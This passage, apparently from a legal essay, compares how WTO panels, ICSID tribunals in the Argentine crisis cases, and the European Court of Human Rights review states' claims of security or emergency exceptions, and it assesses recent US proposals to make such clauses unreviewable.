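The panel assessed how China's actions in Hong Kong had affected relations with other states, without judging the actions themselves. This let it avoid ruling on human rights in a trade case, but it also meant that even well-founded American concerns were not enough without a severe effect on relations.

Much of the evidence came from American government documents. The State Department's 2021 report on Hong Kong said that the United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. Hong Kong also still belonged to 24 international bodies separately from China. A 2020 act of Congress imposed sanctions on people involved in eroding Hong Kong's autonomy but excluded sanctions on its goods, and stated that it did not authorize military force against China. The United States also continued to treat the relabeled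 goods as products of Hong Kong when it calculated customs duty.

Some evidence did point to an emergency. The United States had suspended or ended extradition arrangements, police training and some tax exemptions, and had frozen some people's assets. Canada shared US concerns, and the European Union saw significant signs of an emergency. But, as Chaisse and Olaoye note, there was no evidence that the United States or any other WTO member had severed diplomatic, consular or economic relations with China or Hong Kong. The panel found that the situation lacked the "requisite gravity" (quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*).

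The President's declaration of a national emergency under American law did not prove that there was an emergency under Article XXI, just as President Reagan's similar declaration about Nicaragua had not satisfied the International Court of Justice in 1986.

Continuing trade is useful evidence because anyone can check it and a government cannot easily hide it, but relying on it can discourage restraint. Saudi Arabia cut every tie with Qatar, which the panel counted as evidence of an emergency, while a different panel counted it against the United States that its measures were limited and spared most trade. A government that expects to rely on the exception may therefore benefit from a more drastic response.

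One argument for the approach is that breaking off relations hurts a government's own country, so it is unlikely to do so merely to win a trade case. But a complete break with China would probably hurt the United States far more than the break with Qatar hurt Saudi Arabia, so American restraint is weaker evidence that the United States saw no serious threat. The approach does not always require a government to end all contact. Saudi Arabia and Qatar still cooperated in some international bodies, and the panel in their case did not think this ended the emergency.

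### Where each defense succeeded or failed

All the panels decided for themselves whether there was an emergency, but they justified doing so differently. The Saudi panel followed the 2019 interpretation, which both parties accepted, although the United States and Bahrain argued that the clause was wholly self-judging. In the labeling case, the United States was the respondent and contested that interpretation, so the panel did its own analysis of the clause's text.

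| Measure | Emergency? | Good-faith review | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian transit restrictions | Yes | Passed | Won |
| Saudi measures that kept lawyers from beIN | Yes | Passed | Won |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ | Yes | Failed the plausibility test | Lost |
| American steel and aluminum duties | No | Not reached | Lost |
| American labeling rule for Hong Kong goods | No | Not reached | Lost |

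Neither American defense reached the good-faith stage. The labeling panel left open whether "which it considers" covers a state's choice of essential interests or only the necessity of its action, because it needed to decide that only if it went on to review the rest of the clause.

The objective condition therefore did more to limit the exception than the check on honesty did. A panel that finds no emergency does not have to accuse a government of bad faith or decide what its security requires. It can often rely on public records, as both American cases show. However, a government that sincerely and reasonably believes it faces a threat can still lose because the treaty does not list that kind of threat.

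### The fate of the reports

Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals, and the dispute ended without a decision on the appeal (the 2022 labeling report lists it as "terminated while appeal pending"). The WTO therefore never adopted the panel's report, and neither the finding for Saudi Arabia on the lawyers nor the finding against it on beoutQ became binding.

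The United States rejected the steel rulings on the day they came out. Farge and Blenkinsop (2022) noted in *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* that an appeal would go into a legal void. The United States later appealed the steel reports, and on 26 January 2023 it appealed the labeling report. Chaisse and Olaoye suggest that the labeling appeal may be self-contradictory, since the United States had itself paralyzed the body it was appealing to. The appeal still kept the report from becoming binding. The United States also began seeking agreement with the other members on how to interpret Article XXI.

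Negotiations ended other complaints about the metal duties. The European Union, Canada and Mexico withdrew theirs after reaching agreements with the United States, according to the law firm alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. India also settled, so the panel's six-page report of August 2023 recorded the settlement without ruling on the duties (WTO, *United States*, 2023).

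A report that never becomes binding can still influence later panels. The labeling panel used the Saudi report as one of its two examples of a real emergency, although the WTO had not adopted it. By appealing, the United States could avoid any legal duty to change its tariffs or labels, but later panels could still draw on the reasoning in the appealed reports.

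## The United States' case for unreviewable clauses

After losing the steel and labeling cases, the United States set out to change the rule the panels had applied. In January 2023 it told the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that starting to judge national security at the WTO had been "a mistake". The Biden administration developed this position in a paper of December 2024, and the Trump administration developed it further in papers of December 2025 and March 2026. Other governments cannot easily ignore these papers because, as Kho and colleagues explain, the United States has made agreement on the issue a precondition for restoring the WTO's dispute system.

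### Why leave security to governments

The United States makes its fullest recent case for unreviewable clauses in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). It argues that each country has the sovereign right and responsibility to protect its essential security, and that the WTO agreement leaves judgments about that security to governments. It calls litigation futile because no member "would or should be expected to withdraw" a measure it considers necessary for its security. It also says that ruling on such inherently political matters damages the WTO as a place to negotiate.

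Each claim can be supported by arguments that the paper doesn't make. How serious a threat is depends on who faces it. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* gives the example of a threat by St. Kitts and Nevis, which could look credible to Grenada but not to the United States. A panel of trade specialists has no intelligence service, and its members don't bear the consequences if they underestimate a danger.

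Other governments have claimed the right to judge for themselves. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina complained to the GATT about a British ban on its goods. The European Economic Community, speaking for Britain, replied that such measures needed no notification, justification or approval. Canada said the GATT had no competence over the political issue. In 1996 the European Communities challenged American sanctions over trade with Cuba, but the two sides negotiated a settlement and let the panel lapse. This history shows that governments were reluctant to litigate security, though not that they agreed on the law. By 2019 the European Union was arguing that a panel could fully review whether an emergency existed.

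Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, also support the other two claims. Both are former general counsels of the Office of the US Trade Representative, and Wolff was later a deputy head of the WTO. They expect a government that has publicly defended a measure on security grounds to refuse to back down, even when its case is weak. They also think the rulings reward the wrong conduct. Russia won, while the United States lost over a fairly mild response to the crackdown in Hong Kong and might have won if it had declared hostilities with China.

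### What an authoritative interpretation would do

The United States proposes an authoritative interpretation, a decision by the WTO's members on what a provision means. It would cover the security exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. Each member would decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present. If a government invoked the exception in a dispute, the panel would "limit its report" to noting the invocation, without reviewing it. Russia had asked for the same outcome in its dispute with Ukraine.

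A panel that only notes that a government has invoked the clause does not rule on whether the measure broke the rules. The complaining government would therefore have no finding of breach to support a demand for the measure's withdrawal or a request to retaliate.

Article IX:2 of the agreement establishing the WTO requires a three-fourths majority of the members for such an interpretation, or 125 of the current 166. Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, warns that the proposal is procedurally viable because no single member could veto it. But the WTO nearly always decides by consensus, and the African Group reaffirmed its support for that practice in March 2026. The United States would need the votes of many governments that have little reason to give up review of American tariffs.

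Article IX:2 is also a legal obstacle, because it bars members from using interpretations to undermine the separate rules on amending the agreements. The labeling panel found that the English, French and Spanish texts all put the listed circumstances outside the state's own judgment. Opponents could therefore say that the United States is presenting an amendment of Article XXI as an interpretation. The United States could answer that the 2019 panel admitted that the grammar of the opening words allowed the wider reading, and that the members, unlike a panel, are entitled to choose among possible readings.

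### The Yaoundé conference and after

The Office of the US Trade Representative announced the March 2026 paper just before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. According to Third World Network, the United States wanted a procedural outcome there, followed by reform based on members' own submissions. Third World Network quotes a draft declaration in which ministers would have acknowledged that the WTO needed reform and committed to work on it urgently, despite "differing views on the challenges and solutions". The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities. Ministers sent the reform package back to the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences.

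The conference chair hoped that the Council would adopt the declaration and a work plan in May. In late June the Council's chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, launched a new phase of talks, while the Dispute Settlement Body handled dispute settlement separately. The Council met again on 5 and 6 October and made no concrete decisions on the proposed reforms (McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Kelly acknowledged that the reform schedule was "overloaded" (Trade β Blog (2026), in *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*). The interpretation is still a proposal, and panels can still follow the earlier rulings.

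### Does the text leave security to governments?

In USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019), written for Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates, the United States stressed that "nothing" in the GATT prevents a member from taking "any action" that it considers necessary. But Article XX, on general exceptions, also provides that nothing in the agreement prevents the measures it covers, and panels routinely review those measures. The American argument therefore depends on the words "it considers", and the panels have explained why those words do not apply to the list of circumstances that follows them.

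The United States has better evidence in its own delegation's summary of the 1947 draft charter. In a passage quoted by Maruyama and Wolff, the delegation wrote that members could apply the security exceptions "as they themselves determine". But the summary was meant to answer concerns in Congress, so it is weak evidence of what other countries thought they had accepted.

### Is litigation futile?

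The United States' conduct so far fits its futility argument. It appealed the rulings on steel and labels and did not withdraw the measures in response. But governments also resist rulings that have nothing to do with security. In January 2026 a panel found that American tax credits for clean energy projects broke WTO rules by paying a bonus for using American steel and components. The United States did not contest the breach and relied only on the public morals exception. It lost, and in February it appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

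Naidu counts more than thirty such appeals by all members, over half of them by developing countries. The day after it appealed in the clean energy case, the United States blocked, for the 95th time in a row, a proposal by 130 countries to fill the Appellate Body's seats. Litigation is now futile partly because the United States has blocked these appointments. A working system could authorize the injured country to retaliate up to a set amount, which would be valuable even though the system could not force a government to drop a security measure.

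Ending review would not fix the results that Maruyama and Wolff find perverse, either. Under the American interpretation, Russia would have avoided any finding of breach without having to show an emergency. Saudi Arabia would have avoided a finding of breach for failing to prosecute beoutQ, and that failure is the only measure that a panel has found implausible as a protection of security. Maruyama and Wolff's objection is a reason to rewrite the exception so that an aggressor cannot use it, which would give a panel more to decide.

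### Industrial policy and weaker states

Naidu's main worry is that governments would relabel industrial policy as security. The clean energy case shows the scrutiny they could avoid by doing so. To test the claim about public morals, the panel read the law, its legislative history and statements by officials, and found that they concerned energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. It also noted that projects using foreign steel lost only the bonus and kept the main credit, which fits poorly with the claim that the goods were immoral. Under the American interpretation, a government that invoked security instead would face none of this scrutiny, a result Naidu calls a "zone of immunity".

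The United States did invoke the security exception in that case, but only for a rule that denied a tax credit to electric vehicles with certain foreign links. After the United States ended the credit, China withdrew its claims about it in October 2025, so the panel never ruled on the defense.

In its March 2026 paper, however, the United States opposes self-judgment in another part of WTO law. Members may declare themselves to be developing countries and so claim longer deadlines and lighter obligations. The United States says this makes no sense today, because relatively rich members use the status to avoid commitments. It wants objective criteria, and in 2019 it proposed excluding from the status members of the OECD and the G20, high-income countries, and any member with at least 0.5 percent of world trade in goods. It also says in the 2026 paper that naming and shaming does too little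 to make members report their trade measures.

The United States could reply that a threat to security, unlike income or trade, cannot be measured. That distinction is fair when the issue is whether a measure is necessary. It is much less convincing when the issue is whether a war or other emergency exists, which panels have so far judged largely from public records.

Naidu also argues that the exception would in practice protect only states with enough geopolitical weight to sustain a claim of security. This goes a little too far, since Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have all relied on it, and a small state could invoke an unreviewable clause as easily as a large one. The inequality lies mainly in retaliation, because a large state can punish a small one that invokes the clause, while a small state has little to threaten in return.

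### Free invocation at a price

The December 2024 paper offered injured countries the right to bring non-violation claims for lost trade benefits in exchange for giving up review. The idea goes back to the negotiations on the GATT and the planned trade organization. In January 1948 a working party said that a security measure taken in wartime or an international emergency could be "entirely consistent with the Charter" and still entitle the countries it harmed to complain. The working party did not say who would decide whether there was an emergency.

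IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) describes a bargain in which the injured country would not challenge the invocation, and the invoking country would not contest the injured country's claim unless that country had already retaliated. An arbitrator would decide only how much trade was lost because of the measure, and the injured country could withdraw tariff concessions of equal value. This answered two concerns raised earlier on the blog, that non-violation claims are hard to win and that their remedy may be weaker than the one for a breach. The post left open how members would formalize the guidelines and whether the United States was ready for the number of arbitrations its own measures might bring.

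The March 2026 paper repeats the demand for an interpretation but does not mention non-violation claims. A later post, IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, asks whether the Trump administration still accepts them as the proper remedy. The question is serious because the paper would limit a panel to noting the invocation "in any dispute" where a member relies on the exception. Read literally, that could block a non-violation claim too.

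Non-violation claims may also be unavailable for intellectual property, because WTO members have long had a moratorium on them under TRIPS. IISD, a research institute, reported that the ministers in Yaoundé sent the decision on extending it back to Geneva. If the moratorium continues, a country in Qatar's position could lose review of the security claim and have no non-violation claim to replace it.

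Maruyama and Wolff would go further than the December 2024 paper by making the response automatic. A government could invoke the exception freely but would then have about 60 days to agree on compensation with the countries it had harmed, for example by lowering its tariffs on their other goods. If the talks failed, those countries could restrict an equal amount of its trade without asking a panel first. The invoking government could go to a panel only to argue that the response was too large. The GATT already has a similar procedure for a country that wants to withdraw a tariff concession permanently.

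They also describe a slower version, in which a panel would have 60 days to estimate the damage before the parties negotiated. Either version could begin without an amendment to the WTO agreements if enough members agreed to follow it. They considered letting members opt out of security disputes altogether, but rejected this because injured countries might then retaliate without limit.

### A worked example

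Suppose country A puts a 25 percent tariff on steel and justifies it on security grounds. Country B is a large trading partner and country C a small one. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly steel exports to A before the tariff | $800 million | $60 million |
| Yearly steel exports to A after the tariff | $500 million | $20 million |
| Lost trade per year | $300 million | $40 million |
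| Yearly imports from A | $6 billion | $100 million |
| Share of those imports it must restrict to match its loss | 5% | 40% |

If B and A cannot agree on compensation, B may raise its own tariffs until it buys $300 million less from A each year. By then B has lost about $50 million in sales over the 60 days. Maruyama and Wolff estimate that a full WTO case takes three to five years, during which B would lose between $900 million and $1.5 billion.

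If B instead cuts its imports from A by $450 million, A can bring a case about the extra $150 million. Even this limited dispute can be difficult, because the panel has to estimate what B would have sold without the tariff. If demand for steel was falling anyway and B would have sold only $700 million, its loss is $200 million, not $300 million. But the panel does not have to decide whether A was in danger.

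C has the same right, but it is much less useful to C. To match its loss, C must restrict 40 percent of what it buys from A, which may include medicines or machinery that it cannot easily get elsewhere. If A exports $2 trillion a year in total, it would lose $40 million, or 0.002 percent of its exports. Naidu makes the same complaint about ordinary WTO retaliation, where a small country may win a ruling that it cannot enforce. Compensation would help C more, but A has little reason to offer any.

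Country A also loses the same amount whether it faces a real threat or invented one to protect its steel mills. Maruyama and Wolff expect that loss to discourage doubtful claims, and it probably would when the injured countries are large. But a rich government can decide that protecting an industry is worth the loss, and a poorer one with a genuine emergency may be unable to bear it.

Rebalancing works best when a measure reduces trade by a measurable amount. Hong Kong's complaint about the American labels was more about its status than lost sales, so equal retaliation would have given it almost nothing. Rebalancing suits arms control even less. If one state stops limiting its missiles, the other can do the same, but then neither is restrained and both may be less safe.

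### Clauses that already follow the American view

The United States also relies on its other trade agreements, many of which it says reflect the same understanding of security. *The Evolution of the Essential Security Exception* (Mendenhall, 2012) reports that negotiators tried for years to avoid discussing these exceptions openly. The later texts are more explicit, and they differ from the GATT in ways that weaken the American argument about the GATT.

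Under the footnote in the 2006 agreement with Peru, a tribunal can still hear the case, but it must find that the exception applies. If "it considers necessary" alone had this effect, the footnote would have been unnecessary. The United States can say that it added the footnote only for clarity, which is plausible for a government that expects others to contest its reading. Even so, the footnote shows how easily drafters can exclude review when both sides want to, and the GATT has no similar provision.

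The Peruvian wording also goes further than the proposed WTO interpretation in that it requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies, and therefore to excuse the measure. Under the WTO interpretation, a panel would only note the invocation, which leaves open whether there was a breach.

Article 32.2 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, keeps the self-judging language but has no list of circumstances, so a government does not have to show a war, an emergency or a link to military supplies. The 2019 panel's main argument, that a list of limits must limit something, does not apply to such a clause. The duty of good faith remains, so a panel could still ask whether the government honestly saw a security interest and whether the measure could plausibly protect it. That is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the United States lost both of its WTO cases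 on whether an emergency existed, which this clause does not require, before the panels reached good faith.

The clauses in the Peruvian and North American agreements let a state excuse itself, but the reciprocal trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 appears to let one state's security judgment activate the other state's duty. If the United States restricts imports from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable.

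This changes the objection to potestative conditions. Malaysia has accepted a real obligation, but the United States decides when that obligation begins and, by choosing its own restriction, largely decides what Malaysia must do. The clause applies in only one direction, so Malaysia cannot use it against the United States as Norway used France's reservation. Malaysia's main protection is the chance to negotiate over timing. A government has more reason to insist on outside review of this kind of duty than of a partner's right to excuse itself, because a mistaken or dishonest judgment would oblige the government to act against a third country that has done it no harm.

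## Emergency clauses in Argentina's investment cases and the European Convention

The United States did not always keep security judgments for itself in its treaties. Its 1991 investment treaty with Argentina exempts "necessary" measures, without adding "it considers", and lets investors take disputes to arbitrators. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001, five tribunals decided whether this exemption excused the government's treatment of American companies. Two largely excused Argentina and three did not excuse it at all. The European Convention on Human Rights also has outsiders decide whether there is an emergency, but it leaves the decision to a permanent court, which openly gives governments some latitude and has been much more consistent than the tribunals.

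### Article XI and the crisis of 2001

Under Article XI, the treaty "shall not preclude" measures necessary to maintain public order, to fulfil a state's duties concerning international peace and security, or to protect "its own essential security interests". An American company that thinks Argentina has broken the treaty can sue at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. ICSID has no permanent judges, so three arbitrators usually hear each case, and their award binds only the parties.

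Argentina privatized its gas industry in the early 1990s, when the law fixed the peso at one dollar. To attract foreign buyers, the government let gas companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and adjust them for American inflation. Four American energy companies, CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, bought shares in gas businesses on those terms. Continental Casualty, an American insurer, owned an Argentine insurance company that held bank deposits and government securities.

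The ICSID tribunal in LG&E's case described Argentina's economic collapse. In the last quarter of 2001 the central bank lost $11 billion, or 40 percent of its liquid reserves. Unemployment reached almost 25 percent, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. On 1 December the government limited withdrawals to prevent a run on the banks. Dozens of people died in the riots and looting that followed, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December.

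In January 2002 Argentina adopted an Emergency Law that officials had drafted in six days. It ended the fixed exchange rate, converted gas tariffs into pesos at the old rate of one to one, and abolished the inflation adjustments. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value, so the gas companies' tariffs were worth far less in dollars.

### How the five tribunals ruled

Argentina argued that Article XI was self-judging, so a tribunal could review only whether Argentina had acted in good faith. Its expert, the American lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, said that the United States had moved towards this view of such clauses after losing the Nicaragua case in 1986, and that reciprocity entitled Argentina to the same reading. José Alvarez, the investors' expert, answered that when governments want the power to judge for themselves, they write it expressly into the treaty, as they did in the GATT.

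All five tribunals rejected Argentina's argument that the clause was self-judging. The CMS tribunal pointed to an American treaty with Russia, whose protocol confirms that the treaty's security clause is self-judging. The LG&E tribunal asked what the two governments had understood when they signed Argentina's treaty in November 1991. It found that the United States began to treat such clauses as self-judging only in 1992 (paragraph 213).

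The LG&E tribunal added that a good-faith review "does not significantly differ" from the full review it then conducted (paragraph 214). Other cases suggest the difference is large. In *Djibouti v. France*, the International Court accepted a French judge's reasons without asking how likely the harm was. The CMS tribunal ruled against Argentina, but called Argentina's view of the crisis understandable and said its plea was not an abuse of rights. If the treaty had allowed only a good-faith review, Argentina would probably have won that case.

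| Case | Self-judging? | Did the clause cover the crisis? | Sum awarded, before interest | Annulment committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | No | An economic crisis could qualify, but this one did not | $133.2 million | Criticized the reasoning, left the sum in place |
| LG&E (2006) | No | Yes, from December 2001 to April 2003 | Over $50 million | No ruling |
| Enron (2007) | No | No | $106.2 million | Annulled the sum |
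| Sempra (2007) | No | No | $128 million | Annulled the whole award |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | No | Yes, for most measures | $2.8 million | Left the award in place |

The two tribunals that accepted the defense still ordered Argentina to pay some damages. IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts LG&E's award at more than $50 million, for losses outside the emergency period. Continental Casualty lost most of its claims, but the tribunal held that a restructuring of treasury bills was not necessary, according to Investment Treaty News. Argentina had imposed the restructuring when its economy was already recovering.

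### Importing the customary defense of necessity

Most of the disagreement came from a rule outside the treaty. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, sometimes excuses a state for breaking an international obligation out of necessity. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The state's act must be "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation or of the international community. A state that has contributed to the situation cannot use the defense.

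Article XI requires only that measures be "necessary", but the CMS tribunal read the customary conditions into it. Argentina failed to meet those conditions, so it lost its treaty defense as well as its customary one. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Enron and Sempra tribunals also applied customary law and rejected the defense. The same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, presided over all three cases, so the awards carry less weight than three independent judgments against Argentina would.

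Argentina later challenged the Enron award, objecting that this approach replaced Article XI with a defense that every state has anyway. The investors replied that without Article XI a tribunal might have held that the treaty excluded the customary defense, so the article had a purpose even if its conditions were the same. This could explain why the governments included a clause, but not the wording they chose. For example, Article XI covers measures to maintain public order, which Article 25 does not mention.

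The choice of rule also affects who bears the loss. Article XI determines whether the treaty forbids a measure at all. Customary necessity excuses a breach, and the Commission's articles leave open whether the state must still pay compensation. The CMS tribunal thought Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. The LG&E tribunal relied on Article XI and held that the investors had to bear their losses from the emergency period.

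The LG&E tribunal applied the treaty clause first and used customary law only to support its conclusion. The Continental tribunal took its standard from trade law. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* explains that the tribunal read "necessary" as WTO panels do under the general exceptions in GATT Article XX. A government may fail that test if it could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure, but it need not prove that it had no other choice.

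Desierto's *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures* finds no adequate method of interpretation in the CMS, LG&E, Sempra or Continental awards. The Continental tribunal at least treated "necessary" as having a meaning of its own. But it took that meaning from a GATT article on matters such as public health, although the GATT's drafters had put security in a separate article with different wording.

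### "Only way" and Argentina's own part in the crisis

Economists presented the CMS tribunal with several alternatives to the Emergency Law, including adopting the dollar as Argentina's currency and paying subsidies directly to the people or industries affected. The tribunal declined to say which policy would have been best. It followed the International Law Commission's comment that a state cannot use the defense if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". A government in a financial crisis can nearly always find another lawful policy, so on this reading the defense will almost never succeed.

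The LG&E tribunal said that under Article XI a state "may have several responses at its disposal". Under customary law, it found that "an economic recovery package was the only means to respond to the crisis" (paragraph 257). The two tribunals described Argentina's action at different levels of detail. Argentina had alternatives to converting gas tariffs into pesos, but hardly any to adopting some kind of recovery plan. The LG&E tribunal's broad description makes the customary test too easy to meet, because almost any measure could pass as part of a larger package.

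The tribunals also disagreed about whether Argentina had helped cause the crisis. The CMS tribunal found both foreign and domestic causes, and held that government policies dating back to the 1990s had contributed substantially. The LG&E tribunal put the burden of proof on the investors and held that they had not proved any contribution by Argentina (paragraph 256). Since economic policy plays some part in most financial crises, the result can depend on who must prove the state's contribution and how large it must be to count. In Russia's WTO case, the panel considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant.

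The CMS and LG&E tribunals both called the crisis severe, but they set different thresholds. The CMS tribunal considered it relevant that Argentina had not suffered "total economic and social collapse", and that other countries had renegotiated their obligations in a crisis without abandoning them. The LG&E tribunal was satisfied that Argentina had faced the threat of total collapse. The CMS approach penalizes a government whose emergency measures work, because those measures may prevent the collapse it would have to prove.

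Differences in tribunal membership do not fully explain the split, because two arbitrators signed rulings on both sides of it. Francisco Rezek signed the CMS award in April 2005 and the LG&E decision in September 2006. Albert Jan van den Berg signed the LG&E decision and then, in 2007, the Enron award. Neither published a separate opinion explaining why he had signed both. This does not prove that either man changed his mind, since the evidence and arguments varied somewhat from case to case and arbitrators may compromise to reach a unanimous award. In the subtitle of *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, Reinisch (2006) asks whether the split between the first two rulings was "unnecessary".

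### When the emergency ended

The LG&E tribunal distinguished the actual emergency from the one declared by law. Argentina had repeatedly extended its Emergency Law, which was still in force when the tribunal ruled in 2006. The tribunal remarked that since 1901 the country had spent more time in declared emergencies than out of them. It found that the actual emergency lasted from 1 December 2001, when Argentina limited bank withdrawals, to 26 April 2003, "when President Kirchner was elected" (paragraph 263). Argentina's duties took effect again the next day.

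A government has little reason to announce that the emergency excusing its conduct is over, so an outside body can be most useful in deciding when an emergency ends. But the tribunal's evidence did not support so precise a date. Argentina held the first round of the election on 27 April, Néstor Kirchner won only in May, when his opponent withdrew from the runoff, and nothing in the economy changed overnight. A treaty could avoid such arbitrary dates by setting a time limit in advance and requiring the government to justify any extension.

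### The annulment committees

ICSID does not allow appeals, but a losing party may ask a new three-member committee to annul an award for a few serious defects, such as a manifest excess of powers or a failure to give reasons.

In September 2007 the CMS committee found that the tribunal had wrongly equated Article XI with necessity under customary law. According to the American Society of International Law, the committee said that the tribunal had applied the article "cryptically and defectively" but had still applied it, and so had not manifestly exceeded its powers. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2018) notes that a committee cannot correct even manifest errors of law that it recognizes. The committee annulled a separate finding but left Argentina owing the full $133.2 million.

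Three days later, the Sempra tribunal issued an award with the same flaw. This time the committee treated the flaw as a failure to apply Article XI at all, and in June 2010 it annulled the entire award of $128 million plus interest (Peterson (2010), in *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID*). Mahla quotes the committee's finding that the tribunal had "made a fundamental error in identifying and applying" the law.

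A month later the Enron committee annulled the order to pay $106.2 million, but for a different reason. It criticized how the tribunal had applied the customary defense. The tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without deciding what "only way" means in law. It had not said whether an alternative must work as well as the measure chosen, or whether to judge the government's decision with hindsight. These are good questions, but annulling an award for leaving them open comes close to hearing an appeal. The subtitle of Wilson's *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision* compares the ruling to "moving a bishop vertically", which the rules of chess forbid.

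Sempra's award was annulled, while CMS kept an award with much the same reasoning. Nobody in the ICSID system could prevent such differences by settling the meaning of Article XI for later tribunals. ICSID appoints a new annulment committee for each case, and none binds the next. The Enron committee wrote that it was not for an annulment committee to express its own views on what a treaty means.

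### The change in American investment treaties

The United States had begun to change its wording in 1992, before the first Argentine award, in a treaty with Russia that never entered into force. The 2004 US model investment treaty protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and the 2012 model kept those words. The Argentine awards therefore did not cause the new wording, but they show how much the old wording could cost a government.

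The 2004 model also dropped "public order" from the clause. Under that model, a government facing riots over frozen bank accounts would have to describe its response as protecting an essential security interest. It would have wide latitude to do so, because the model, like the later North American trade agreement, does not list the circumstances that qualify. But the United States made the change, and it writes these treaties with its own future disputes in mind. Argentina could not benefit from the change because the 1991 treaty kept its original wording.

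### Emergencies under the European Convention

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights (a "derogation") in wartime or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must respect the government's other international obligations. The government may never suspend certain protections, including the ban on torture. It must also report its measures and the reasons for them to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organization that created the Convention.

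Article 15 has no self-judging words, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can review every condition in it. The Court first did so in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). In 1957 Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for five months without trial. The Court held that it had to determine for itself whether Ireland met the article's conditions. It defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organized life of the community.

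The Court found that Ireland had reasonably concluded that there was such an emergency. A secret army was operating from Irish territory and attacking targets in Northern Ireland, and its violence had increased sharply in the previous year. The Court then considered whether Ireland could have managed without detention. The ordinary courts had trouble convicting IRA members, partly because people were afraid to testify, and closing the border would have been a severe burden on the population. The Court ruled for Ireland and, unlike the CMS tribunal, did not count an alternative against the government if it would have imposed an extreme burden.

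The *Greek* case had the opposite outcome. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and suspended many rights. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did. Greece had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the Commission made the findings. In its 1969 report, the Commission required an emergency to be actual or imminent, to affect the whole nation, to threaten organized life, and to be too serious for ordinary powers to handle.

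The officers said that they had prevented a communist takeover. The Commission heard witnesses and found, by ten votes to five, that Greece had not proved this claim. Greece announced its withdrawal from the Council of Europe in December 1969, when it faced suspension, and returned after the dictatorship fell in 1974. The case shows that a claimed emergency can fail, but it was easier than most for outsiders to judge, because the government had taken power by force and no free parliament or independent court had endorsed its account. The Court itself did not reject a claimed emergency until 2021, in a case about Armenia's response to protests in 2008.

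### The margin of appreciation

The Court explained its deference in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978). Britain had begun interning suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland in August 1971. Ireland accepted that there was an emergency, in which more than 1,100 people had died by March 1975, but argued that internment went further than necessary. The Court said national authorities were in principle better placed than an international judge to decide whether there was an emergency and how to respond, because they were in direct contact with events. Article 15 left those authorities a wide "margin of appreciation", the Court's term for the latitude it gives governments to make their own assessment, but the Court would still supervise how they used it.

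The Court accepted internment, judging it by what the authorities faced at the time rather than by how well it had worked. It gave them no such latitude over the treatment of 14 detainees, whom interrogators had hooded, exposed to continuous noise, and deprived of sleep and food. It held that this was inhuman and degrading treatment, which the Convention forbids even in an emergency.

The Court has said that the margin covers both whether an emergency exists and how the state responds to it. In practice it has checked the response more closely, as in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain passed a law that let it detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. Britain was the only Convention state to derogate in response to the attacks, and the detainees argued that this made its claim of an emergency doubtful.

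The Court accepted the claim. It said that each government had to assess the danger to its own people, and that a state could act before disaster struck. It gave weight to the views of the British government, Parliament and courts. Lord Hoffmann had disagreed in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, because he thought terrorism threatened lives but not the life of the nation. His reading of the words is more natural, and the Court's broader reading leaves few serious terrorist threats outside Article 15.

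Britain still lost over the detentions. The House of Lords had found in 2004 that they were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners, because the law did not allow the detention of British citizens, who could pose the same threat. The European Court agreed, rejecting the British government's argument that its own highest court had been wrong. It awarded the successful applicants no more than €3,900 each for unlawful detention, partly because Britain had acted in response to an emergency.

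### One-off tribunals and a standing court

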